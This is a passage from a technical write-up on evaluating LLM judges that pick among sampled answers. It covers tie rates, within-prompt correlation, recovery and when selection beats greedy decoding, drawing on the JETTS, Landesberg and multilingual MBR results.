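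Very short answers can tie without being identical. Jinnai used BLEU as the utility for speech transcripts, where "yeah" and "yes" have no words in common and score zero against each other. If all the candidates differ in this way, they all tie, and the selection depends on the tie rule. Duplicates probably had little effect on the 35% figure, because m-ArenaHard prompts usually call for long answers, which rarely match word for word.

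### What the share implies for the gains

All the real gain over greedy decoding must come from the roughly 65% of prompts where the judge chose a random sample.

A chart in the first version of the paper by Khairi and colleagues confirms that the gain is wins minus losses: one selector won 38.4% of English comparisons and lost 36.8%, and the reported gain is 1.6. For MBR with the judge they give an average gain of 7.67 points, which counts English as heavily as the other six languages together. Counting all seven languages equally gives 8.0. If comparisons of the greedy output with itself contribute nothing, the gain on the remaining prompts is

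$$\frac{7.67}{0.645}\approx 12\text{ points}$$

The other average also gives a result that rounds to 12. If there are no further ties, a 12-point gain means 56 wins and 44 losses in every 100 comparisons. So GPT-4o preferred the greedy output on 44% of the prompts where the judge replaced it.

The assumption that identical texts contribute nothing needs checking, because not all of those comparisons seem to have ended in ties. If $t$ is the share of ties, $g$ the gain as a fraction and $n$ the number of prompts, the usual standard error of the gain is

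$$\sqrt{\frac{1-t-g^2}{n}}$$

For pools without the greedy output, the published standard errors are 0.062 to 0.063, which implies that at most a few per cent of comparisons were ties. For the hedged pools, they are 0.056 to 0.059, which implies that 12% to 21% were ties. But the judge selected the greedy output on 31% to 39% of prompts, and in those cases the greedy output was compared with itself. About half of these comparisons therefore seem to have produced a winner instead of a tie.

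GPT-4o may have picked a winner between two identical texts, although the judges in the 2023 Chatbot Arena study always called such pairs a tie. Or the baseline may have come from a separate run and differed slightly, since greedy decoding often isn't repeatable on a real server. If these false wins and losses were evenly split, they would only add noise. If they affected 18% of prompts and the selected answer won 60% of those, they would add 3.6 points to the gain, nearly half of the reported average. Judging each pair in both orders would cancel any such bias caused by position.

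Across the 14 combinations of model and language, the correlation between how often the greedy output is selected and the gain from selection is −0.04. In these data, the greedy share therefore does not help predict where selection helps, though both figures are noisy and a modest relationship could be hidden.

### What to record

The greedy share, the percentage of prompts on which the judge selects the greedy output, measures what the judge prefers, and a very good judge and a useless one can have the same share. Suppose the greedy output is the best candidate on 35% of prompts and the judge returns it on exactly those prompts. The share is 35%, and all of those choices are right. Now suppose the greedy output is best on only 20% of prompts and the judge returns it on a random 35% of prompts. The share is still 35%, but that choice is right on only about 7% of all prompts.

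An experiment that reports a greedy share should therefore record:

- **The tie rule.** It helps to give two figures, the percentage of prompts on which the greedy output had the highest score outright and the percentage on which it was highest or tied.
- **The order of the candidates.** The program should shuffle them for every prompt and store the position of the greedy output.
- **Duplicates.** The results should state whether the count goes by position or by text, and how many samples matched the greedy output exactly.
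- **The greedy share of a text-similarity selector on the same pools.** Such a selector measures only agreement, so its share indicates how often the greedy output wins by being typical.
- **How often the greedy output is truly the best candidate.** This takes human ratings or another independent measure for every candidate, including those the judge rejected. The useful figures are how often the greedy output was best when the judge returned it, and how often the judge returned it when it was best.

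## Measuring whether a judge picks good candidates

The usual check on a judge is to have it score many answers to many prompts, then correlate its scores with reference scores from people or a stronger model. A judge can pass this check and still choose badly. Suppose there are two prompts with two answers each:

| Prompt | Answer | Reference score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.8 | 0.9 |
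| Easy | B | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Hard | C | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Hard | D | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The correlation across the four answers is 0.92, but the judge scores the worse answer higher on both prompts. Its scores mostly reflect which prompt is easier, and that doesn't help with selection, where all the candidates answer the same prompt.

### Separating prompts from answers

Each score can be split into the average for its prompt and a deviation from that average. For candidate $i$ on prompt $x$, let $S$ be the judge's score and $O$ the reference score:

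$$S_{x,i}=\bar S_x+s_{x,i},\qquad O_{x,i}=\bar O_x+o_{x,i}$$

The overall correlation $r$ then has two parts:

$$r=\sqrt{B_S B_O}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{(1-B_S)(1-B_O)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

$B_S$ and $B_O$ are the shares of the variance in judge and reference scores, respectively, that come from differences between prompts. $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the judge's and the reference's average scores for each prompt. The within-prompt correlation, $r_{\text{within}}$, is the correlation between their scores' deviations from those averages. Only the deviations affect selection, because adding the same number to every score in a pool doesn't change which candidate scores highest.

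Researchers who evaluate translation metrics have dealt with the same problem for years. *Ties Matter* (2023) describes how the annual WMT evaluation usually correlated scores within each source sentence, but pooled all the sentences in 2021. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) checks such correlation methods with "sentinel" metrics, one of which uses only the source text and so gives every translation of a sentence the same score. This metric can't rank translations of the same sentence, but it can correlate with quality across sentences if harder sentences get worse translations. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) cites the work that introduced the sentinels as evidence that pooled correlations can be unfair.

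### Tie rate, top-1 accuracy and recovery

Three other measures describe the choice more directly. The first is the tie rate, the share of pairs within a pool to which the judge gives equal scores. Zhang and colleagues give the example of eight answers, of which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs tie, so the tie rate is 54%.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the candidate with the highest reference score. Random choice among four candidates gets 25% if there is a single best one.

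Recovery is the part of the gap between random choice and oracle selection that the judge closes:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{V_{\text{judge}}-V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{oracle}}-V_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $V$ is the average reference score of the answers that a selector returns, taken over all prompts.

Landesberg illustrates the difference between these measures with four candidates worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Random choice gets 0.7425 on average, so oracle selection gains 0.1575. A judge that puts the 0.70 answer first and the 0.90 answer second has ordered five of the six pairs correctly, but its recovery is

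$$\frac{0.70-0.7425}{0.1575}\approx-27\%$$

Another judge might put the 0.90 answer first and the other three in reverse order. It gets only three pairs right and recovers 100%.

Top-1 accuracy reflects the first judge's mistake, but it gives every mistake the same weight. If the candidates were worth 0.90, 0.89, 0.50 and 0.40, choosing the second-best would count as a failure even though it recovers 96% of the possible gain over a random choice.

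### The Chatbot Arena benchmark

Landesberg's study, published in March 2026, measured all of this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four candidates from different policies (combinations of model and instructions). The judge, which Landesberg identifies as GPT-5, gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 100 without an explanation.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 |
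| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs tied | about 67% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. With these shares, the formula above shows that the deviations contribute only about 0.06 to the overall correlation and the prompt averages contribute the other 0.41. The overall correlation would still be 0.41 if the judge had the same prompt averages but could not tell the candidates apart, and it would reach only about 0.63 if the judge's deviations matched the reference perfectly.

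Ties were a large part of why the judge selected poorly. If a judge used $k$ different scores equally often within each pool, $1/k$ of the pairs would tie, so a 67% tie rate corresponds to about one and a half scores. On a subset of 500 prompts, at least two candidates shared the top score 99% of the time, so the judge could hardly ever single out the best answer, though it could sometimes reject a weak one.

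Landesberg's judge used about 20 distinct values, which was a fine enough scale. In a simulation of a somewhat better judge, rounding the scores to 20 values lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding to five values lowered it to 40.8%. The larger problem is that Landesberg's judge gave similar answers the same score. Judges differ in how often they do this. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while Qwen3-235B-A22B gave most solutions a score near 10.

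A finer scale can reduce ties without making the judge more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, fewer answers tied in each of their eight settings. But one judge, GPT-OSS-20B, became less accurate in all four of its settings.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. Landesberg fitted increasing functions that map judge scores to reference scores, which raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges. Recovery fell by only 0.3 points, because an increasing function leaves the candidates in the same order.

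Adding obviously bad candidates makes every measure look better. When Landesberg included answers from a deliberately unhelpful system, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%. The judge was no better at choosing among the four original answers, so even recovery is informative only if the candidates resemble those the judge will choose among in practice.

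### Who supplied the reference scores

The identity of the judge model is uncertain. The prompts and policies appear to be those that *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used to compare whole systems. In that paper, three of the four similar policies ran Llama 3.3 70B, two of them with identical instructions, and the fourth ran Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, and its judge was GPT-4.1-nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.

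The later study describes its judge as GPT-5 at temperature 0, but Landesberg and Narayan report that GPT-5 didn't offer temperature 0 at the time. The study's results also don't fit that description well. In a small additional test, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% by scoring answers separately, nearly four times the main figure of 21.0%. The main figure may therefore come from a much weaker judge than GPT-5.

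If GPT-5 did supply the reference scores, recovery measures agreement with GPT-5, not with people. GPT-5 also scored each answer only once, at temperature 1.0, so the scores contain random error. This error lowers the recovery of even a perfect judge, because the oracle's picks have high reference scores partly by chance. If half of the within-prompt variance in the reference scores were noise, a judge that knew every answer's true quality would have a within-prompt correlation with those scores of only about 0.71.

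### Other judges and other data

Landesberg also compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts. Sign agreement is the share of untied pairs on which the judge and the reference rank the same answer higher.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tie rate | Sign agreement | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
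| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 66.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate on the pairs they separated. GPT-5.2 separated far more of them, which probably explains much of its lead, although being related to GPT-5 may also have helped.

Recovery is within about six points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, and a simple model predicts this. Suppose the judge's and reference's deviations follow normal distributions with correlation $\rho$, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. A candidate whose judge score is $s$ then has an expected reference score of $\rho s$. The judge picks the candidate with the largest $s$, so if $M_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ such scores,

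$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\rho\,M_N}{M_N}=\rho$$

In this model, recovery doesn't depend on the size of the pool, but the absolute gain grows with $M_N$. The rule fails when there are ties or uneven distributions. The model predicts 27% recovery for the main benchmark, six percentage points above the measured figure. Landesberg suggests that choosing from four candidates becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4.

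The rule is less reliable on other data. PPE-MATH has 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, and every answer is objectively right or wrong. Within-prompt differences account for 70% of the variance, so prompt difficulty can't inflate the overall correlation as much. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%. RewardBench 2 and HelpSteer2 had nearly equal within-prompt correlations (0.62 to 0.63), but recovery was 86.7% on RewardBench 2, with four candidates, and 49.5% on HelpSteer2, with two. The within-prompt correlation is therefore a rough guide to recovery and can't replace measuring it.

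Only one of Landesberg's tests matches ordinary best-of-N, in which all the candidates come from the same model. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini judged them and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was 2.2%. That estimate is very uncertain because the test had so few prompts. Recovery on the main benchmark was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.2 points. With similar variation, the margin for 24 prompts would be about 32 points, so the judge's selection could be anywhere from clearly harmful to moderately useful.

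No other team seems to have repeated these measurements, but *Time to REFLECT* provides independent evidence that judges struggle to separate similar answers to the same question. It pairs a research agent's original work with a copy containing one inserted error. When judges scored the two separately, the best judge gave the original a strictly higher score in 46% of pairs with reasoning errors, 55% with tool-use errors and 48% with errors in the final report. Ties count as failures, so these figures don't show how often a judge preferred the flawed copy. Qwen3-32B never scored the original higher in pairs with reasoning errors, very likely because it gave many of them tied scores.

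### Why pairwise judging helped with two candidates and not with four

Landesberg's two tests of pairwise judging point in opposite directions. With two candidates, having the judge read both together raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. With four candidates, a full round robin did worse than independent scores:

| Judge | Prompts | Independent scores | Round robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
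| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

For two candidates, recovery equals $2p-1$, where $p$ is the judge's accuracy when each pair is weighted by its difference in quality and ties count as half right. The improvement therefore corresponds to this accuracy rising from about 61% to 81%. Scoring candidates independently had left most pairs tied, and comparing them directly gave the judge a way to break those ties.

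Sampling error may explain much of the conflict. Scaling the main benchmark's margin of error gives about 16 points for 100 prompts and 25 for 40. The comparison is more precise than that because both formats used the same prompts, but it is probably not precise enough to settle a difference of 11 to 14 points. GPT-4.1-mini's independent scores recovered 43.6% in the five-judge comparison and 26.2% here, a larger gap than the one between the two formats.

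A round robin also brings back ties. Four candidates play six matches, and the program counts each candidate's wins. If the verdicts were coin flips, two or three candidates would tie for first in half of these tournaments. A good judge would produce fewer ties, but a weak one could lose much of the benefit of choosing a winner in each match. Win counts also ignore how decisive each win was.

Position bias is another possible cause. The round robin used one call for each of the six pairs, so the judge saw each pair in only one order. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a round robin in which the judge sees every pair in both orders. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and each candidate's score is the sum of its results.

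The number of candidates probably doesn't fully explain the different result in the round robin. In an exploratory analysis of 3,741 prompts from the main benchmark, Landesberg ranked up to four candidates per prompt using the pairwise verdicts already available. Recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, although almost none of the prompts had verdicts for all six pairs. Pairwise judging helped with more than two candidates on that benchmark, and the round robin result may come from the judge or the small sample.

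The accuracy of a judge's ranking also depends on which pairs it gets wrong. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all agreed with human choices on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges' rankings became much less accurate as more of their errors fell on pairs that differed widely in quality. In tests on school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs when the two texts were swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings were about equally accurate, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69 with the human ranking.

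Brocai and Becker ranked 200 texts at a time, so errors on close pairs had many chances to cancel out. Errors have fewer chances to cancel out in a pool of four, but confusing two nearly equal answers, such as the 0.90 and 0.89 candidates, also lowers the quality of the selected answer only slightly. Two judges with the same pairwise accuracy can therefore have very different recovery, depending on whether they recognise an answer that is much better than the rest.

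### Auditing a judge

These results vary too much between judges and datasets to predict how a given judge will do. Anyone planning to use one can measure it as follows:

1. Build the pools exactly as the finished system will, with the same model, temperature and number of candidates. Don't add weak answers to make the test easier.
2. Choose the prompts at random from real use, and keep them separate from any used to write the judge's instructions. With labels for about 500 prompts, Landesberg's estimate of recovery had a 95% interval of 17% to 29%. A test of 100 prompts can detect only large differences. Labelling mainly the prompts with close judge scores made the estimate less precise than random choice did.
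3. Get reference scores for every candidate, including those the judge rejects. Human raters are the best source for chat, and automatic checks are better where answers are right or wrong. If a model must do it, use a strong one from a different family than the judge and the generator, and have people check a sample. Score some answers twice to see how noisy the labels are.
4. Shuffle the candidates before judging, and hide which model or setting produced them. For pairwise judging, show every pair in both orders.
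5. Run independent scoring and pairwise judging on the same pools. When several candidates share the top score, use the average of their reference scores as the result, which is what random tie-breaking would give in the long run.
6. Report recovery, top-1 accuracy, within-prompt correlation and tie rate, along with the number of prompts and candidates. Calculate recovery from the averages over all prompts, since a pool of equally good answers has no gap to divide by. To get confidence intervals, resample whole prompts, because the scores within a pool are related.
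7. Give the average reference scores for the judge's choice, random choice, oracle selection and the greedy output. Recovering 60% of a tiny gap may not be worth the cost, and a judge that beats random choice may still do worse than the greedy output.

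## When returning the greedy output is the better choice

Recovery compares a judge with random choice from the pool, but a system without selection would usually return the greedy output. A judge is therefore worth using only if its gain over random choice is larger than any lead the greedy output has over the average sample.

### Greedy decoding against a single sample

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared the greedy output with the average sample for GPT-4-Turbo and six open-weight chat models. They drew between 16 and 128 samples per question at temperature 1.0. The last column shows greedy decoding's lead over the average sample, averaged across the seven models, in points out of 100.

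| Benchmark | Task | Models on which greedy led | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Programming | 7 of 7 | +15.8 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult, mostly technical requests | 6 of 7 | +3.9 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 7 of 7 | +3.8 |
| MMLU-Redux | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 6 of 7 | +0.9 |
| MixEval | Short answers to factual questions | 5 of 7 | +0.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | General chat | 1 of 7 | −0.4 |

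Greedy decoding's lead over the average sample is largest in programming, probably because one badly sampled token can break a whole program. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 58.5% of the HumanEval problems with greedy decoding and an average of 31.8% with sampling.

AlpacaEval is a weak exception. Sampling beat greedy decoding there for six models, but for five of them the lead was no more than about one standard deviation of a single sampling run. Song and colleagues suggest that sampling led because AlpacaEval's prompts are easier and because half of them ask for information. Their results on WildBench, a set of real user requests, cast doubt on the second explanation, because greedy decoding led on requests for information or advice for all three models tested there. On creative tasks, the two methods were level for two of the three.

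Khairi and colleagues found no exception for Aya Expanse 8B in chat, mathematics or translation, at any temperature from 0.3 to 1.0. Their chat prompts were closer to Arena-Hard's than to AlpacaEval's, so the two studies don't conflict.

An average can hide large differences on single questions. On one GSM8K problem, Qwen2-7B's greedy output gave the right answer, while 89% of its 128 samples were wrong. At that rate, nine samples would all be wrong 35% of the time, and a selector would then have no right answer to choose unless its pool included the greedy output. However, the greedy output reached the correct number through faulty reasoning, by subtracting a price of six dollars from ten classes, so a judge that checked the steps might have rejected it.

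These results come from ordinary instruction-tuned models and may not hold for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The Qwen3 model card (2025) warns against greedy decoding in thinking mode, which can cause worse answers and endless repetition. DeepSeek recommends a temperature of about 0.6 for its reasoning model R1, also to prevent repetition. For reasoning models, and for commercial models that no longer accept a temperature of 0, the sensible baseline is one sample at the recommended settings.

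### The break-even point

Let $m$ be the average quality of the candidates, $g$ the quality of the greedy output and $o$ the quality under oracle selection, all averaged over the same prompts and pools. If the greedy output is in the pool, it counts towards $m$ and $o$ as well. A judge with recovery $R$ returns answers of average quality

$$V_{\text{judge}}=m+R\,(o-m)$$

This is higher than $g$ only if

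$$R>c=\frac{g-m}{o-m}$$

Suppose $m=0.60$, $g=0.65$ and $o=0.80$. The break-even recovery $c$ is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. A judge that recovers 21%, as Landesberg's main judge did on its own benchmark, would score 0.60 + 0.21 × 0.20 = 0.642, below greedy decoding's 0.65.

If the baseline is a single sample, as for a reasoning model, $g$ equals $m$ on average and the break-even recovery is zero. Any judge that beats random choice then improves the answers, although the gain may not justify the extra computation.

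Normalised helpfulness measures the judge from the greedy output instead of from random choice:

$$h=\frac{V_{\text{judge}}-g}{o-g}$$

Substituting the expression for $V_{\text{judge}}$ and dividing through by $o-m$ gives

$$h=\frac{R-c}{1-c}$$

In the example, $h$ is (0.21 − 0.25)/0.75, or about −0.05. Random choice has a recovery of zero, so its normalised helpfulness is $-c/(1-c)$, or −0.33 here. A score between −0.33 and zero would mean the judge can tell good answers from bad ones somewhat, but not well enough to justify replacing the greedy output.

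### The JETTS benchmark

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Judge Evaluation for Test-Time Scaling (JETTS), which uses this measure. JETTS tests ten judges with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on answers from eight generating models. Three of its datasets cover mathematics, three cover programming and two test how well a model follows instructions. Not every model answers every dataset, so there are 44 combinations of generating model and dataset.

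Each pool contains the greedy output and nine samples drawn at temperature 1.0. In the round robin, the judge compares all 45 pairs in both orders, which takes 90 calls. An answer gets one point if it wins in both orders, and both answers get half a point if the verdicts conflict. In the other format, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 5.

The table shows normalised helpfulness in the round robin. Each column averages the published scores over generating models and datasets. The two instruction-following datasets are AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo grades the answers, and IFEval, where a program checks whether the answers obey the instructions.

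| Judge | Mathematics | Programming | AlpacaEval | IFEval | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.28 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.13 | −0.12 | 0.38 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.09 | −0.15 | 0.47 | −0.06 | 0.01 |
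| OffsetBias 8B | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.25 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.08 | −0.30 | 0.37 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.09 | −0.38 | 0.34 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Random choice | −0.28 | −0.17 | 0.06 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

The tenth judge, Themis 8B, can only rate single answers, and scored −0.15 overall.

Random choice's score of −0.19 implies that a judge must recover about 16% of the gap between random and oracle selection to match greedy decoding. Skywork-Critic 70B, the best of these judges, scored 0.18, which corresponds to recovering about 31% of the gap, so about half of its gain over random choice only brought it level with greedy decoding. Both percentages are rough because the scores are averages of ratios.

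In programming, selecting with any of the six judges below 70 billion parameters in the table gave worse results than the greedy output. Selecting with either of the two Prometheus judges was also worse than choosing at random. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 of the judges' critiques and found high scores for wrong answers that were easy to follow and complaints about the style of correct ones. Giving SFR-Judge 8B special instructions for mathematics and programming didn't help.

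Every judge, including Prometheus-2 7B, beat greedy decoding on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues used Prometheus-2 7B as the main judge in their MBR experiments, so their AlpacaEval gains over greedy decoding don't indicate how well it would choose between programs. The greedy output is also easy to beat on AlpacaEval. For Qwen2.5 72B, greedy decoding had a win rate of 52.0% and random choice 56.8%, so the break-even recovery was negative. The judges may also share some of GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, which would help them on AlpacaEval but not on IFEval.

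### Stronger generators and weaker formats

A good judge can improve the results of a weak generating model more than those of a strong one. When SFR-Judge 70B selected the outputs, Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K rose from 85.7% to 93.7%, a normalised helpfulness of 0.75. Qwen2.5 72B stayed at 95.7%, and even oracle selection would have raised it only to 97.9%. Across the mathematics datasets, selection by judges about a tenth of the size of the generating model did worse than greedy decoding on average. In programming, increasing the judge's size relative to the generator made no clear difference.

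On the same GSM8K pools from Llama 3.1 8B, random choice scored 82.1%, greedy decoding 85.7% and oracle selection 96.4%, so the break-even recovery was 25%. Prometheus-2 7B recovered 22% and scored 85.2%. Its selections were correct on six fewer of the 1,319 problems than greedy decoding, too few to show that the judge was really worse, but it used 90 calls per problem without improving accuracy.

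Single ratings usually did worse than the round robin. On those pools, SFR-Judge 70B scored 88.3% with ratings and 93.7% in the round robin. The judges were too lenient and often gave several answers the top score, and the most lenient gave all ten answers the same high rating. JETTS averages over tied answers, so a judge that rates everything equally gets the same score as random choice, which is below greedy decoding on most of the datasets. Returning the greedy output whenever it ties for first place would avoid most of that loss. The Prometheus judges were an exception, with better overall scores from ratings (−0.11 and −0.08) than from the round robin.

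A judge may do well on other benchmarks and still have these problems. On RewardBench, Skywork-Critic 8B was only about 4 points less accurate than the 70B version, but its normalised helpfulness on JETTS was 0.04, compared with 0.18 for the 70B. RewardBench pairs answers from different models, which often differ in style, whereas all the answers in a JETTS pool come from one model.

On GSM8K and MATH, no judge reliably beat majority voting. Majority voting, which needs no judge, scored 90.8% for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. It is therefore often a better fallback than the greedy output when questions have a short final answer.

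JETTS also tested whether judges could improve the greedy output instead of replacing it. The judge wrote a critique, the generating model revised its answer up to nine times, and the judge chose among the versions. No judge's revisions beat both greedy decoding and ordinary selection on average. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, judges most often chose the original greedy output.

### Where every judge lost

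In six of the 44 combinations, all nine judges in the round robin did worse than the greedy output. Two involved Qwen2.5 models on CHAMP, a set of competition mathematics problems, three involved programming, and one was Llama 3.1 70B on IFEval. The break-even recovery ranged from 17% to 41% and was highest for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on HumanEval+, where greedy decoding solved 86.6% of the problems and random choice 81.5%. The best judge there, SFR-Judge 70B, had a normalised helpfulness of −0.33.

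All nine judges were compared with the same greedy outputs, so their losses are not independent, and a lucky set of greedy outputs would make every judge look worse. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the greedy score has a standard error of about 2.7 points, roughly half its lead over random choice. CHAMP is also small, with 270 problems. Luck is a less likely explanation for the results on BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 problems and where all nine judges lost to the greedy output on answers from Llama 3.1 70B.

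*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same problems, in areas including programming and multi-step reasoning. If so, a judge about as capable as the generating model will sometimes reject correct greedy outputs.

All the JETTS judges date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger current models should recover more. But a better generator can raise the break-even point by narrowing the gap between its greedy output and the best candidate.

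### Deciding when to override the greedy output

Practitioners should choose between selection and greedy decoding separately for each task, since the same judge can improve results in chat and worsen them in programming. The audit in the previous section provides $m$, $g$, $o$ and the judge's recovery, and $m$, $g$ and $o$ determine the break-even point.

1. If $o-g$ is too small to matter, return the greedy output always. Even a perfect judge would add little.
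2. If the judge's choices score no better than the greedy outputs, return the greedy output by default. A margin rule, described below, may still find a use for the judge.
3. If the judge's choices are clearly better, use selection and return the greedy output when it ties for first place.
4. If the difference is too small to call, test more prompts or keep greedy decoding, which costs less.

Comparing the greedy output with the selected one requires enough prompts. On tasks with right and wrong answers, only prompts where exactly one of the two outputs is correct affect the difference in accuracy. If these make up 10% of 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, and with 2,000 prompts it falls to about 0.7.

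A margin rule keeps the greedy output unless the judge scores a sample at least $\delta$ points higher. If $q$ is true quality, $y_g$ the greedy output and $\hat y$ the judge's favourite sample, the rule's average quality is

$$V(\delta)=g+P(\text{override})\;\mathbb{E}\big[q(\hat y)-q(y_g)\mid\text{override}\big]$$

Suppose a judge overrides the greedy output on 60% of prompts and lowers quality by 0.01 on average when it does. Selection then lowers average quality by 0.006 across all prompts. If requiring a margin cuts the overrides to 20% of prompts, and those raise quality by 0.03 on average, selection with the same judge raises the overall average by 0.006. In the worked MBR example, A beat the greedy output by 0.25 because of a single judgement, so a margin of 0.5 would have kept the greedy output.

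This works only if large score differences go with real improvements, and Landesberg's results suggest they may not. Landesberg tested a related rule, which sends a prompt to a stronger judge when the margin between the top two scores is small. On a sample of 500 prompts, the correlation between that margin and the benefit of using the stronger judge was 0.01. The top score was tied so often that the margin was nearly always zero and couldn't separate harmless choices from harmful ones. When a quarter of the prompts could be sent to the stronger judge, choosing them by margin captured 5% of the possible gain over choosing them at random.

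Two other signals did better. One was how much the judge's scores varied when it scored each answer five times, and the other was the width of the 95% interval it gave when asked for its uncertainty. Each had a correlation of 0.26 with the benefit, and choosing prompts by interval width captured 26% of the possible benefit. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time, but wider ones still tended to go with worse mistakes.

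Landesberg fell back to a stronger judge, not to the greedy output, so these results are only indirect evidence about a greedy fallback. They suggest avoiding a margin based on one coarse score per answer. Averaging five scores reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, so a margin could separate the top answers more often. With pairwise judging, a simple equivalent is to override the greedy output only if the judge prefers the sample in both presentation orders.

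The value of $\delta$ should be chosen on one set of prompts and then compared with greedy decoding on another. A very large $\delta$ always returns the greedy output, so the best $\delta$ on the first set can never do worse than greedy decoding on that set, even if the judge's scores are pure noise.

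## How well judge-based selection works on different tasks

Khairi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of selectors across tasks. They used the same models, the same judge and hedged pools of five answers for chat, mathematics and translation. Command A was the judge for MBR, CHOPS and X-MBR. CHOPS shows the judge all five answers at once, with a checklist, and X-MBR adds pseudo-references in another language. For best-of-N, a reward model scored the answers.

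The table shows the gain over greedy decoding. Chat gains are wins minus losses in GPT-4o's comparisons. Mathematics gains are percentage points of correct answers on MGSM, a set of school problems that people translated into several languages. Translation gains are XCOMET points. The figures for other languages are averages over six.

| Task | Model | Greedy score | MBR, judge | CHOPS | X-MBR | Reward model |
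|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, English | Aya | – | +6.4 | +13.6 | +13.2 | +5.2 |
| Chat, other | Aya | – | +6.8 | +13.1 | +10.1 | +5.1 |
| Chat, English | Qwen3 | – | +4.8 | +7.2 | +9.6 | +12.8 |
| Chat, other | Qwen3 | – | +1.4 | +7.1 | +10.9 | +7.5 |
| Mathematics, English | Aya | 77.8 | +7.4 | +7.8 | +9.4 | +13.2 |
| Mathematics, other | Aya | 69.5 | +6.9 | +7.4 | +9.5 | +12.2 |
| Mathematics, English | Qwen3 | 95.7 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +2.1 |
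| Mathematics, other | Qwen3 | 84.5 | +2.7 | +2.5 | +4.1 | +5.2 |
| Translation from English | Aya | 82.9 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −1.9 | +2.3 |
| Translation from English | Qwen3 | 80.7 | −0.6 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +2.7 |

### Open-ended chat

Averaged over all 14 combinations of model and language, X-MBR gained 10.6 points in chat, CHOPS 10.1, the reward model 6.7 and ordinary MBR 4.3. The standard error for one combination is 5.4 to 6.1 points. The standard error of the 14-combination average would be about 1.5 points if the errors were independent, but it is probably larger because the languages share translated prompts.

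MBR with the judge scored below greedy decoding for Aya in Russian (−5.2) and for Qwen3 in Chinese (−4.0) and German (−2.4). The reward model scored 0.4 points below greedy decoding for Aya in Japanese and for Qwen3 in German, while CHOPS and X-MBR never scored below it. None of these drops is larger than its standard error.

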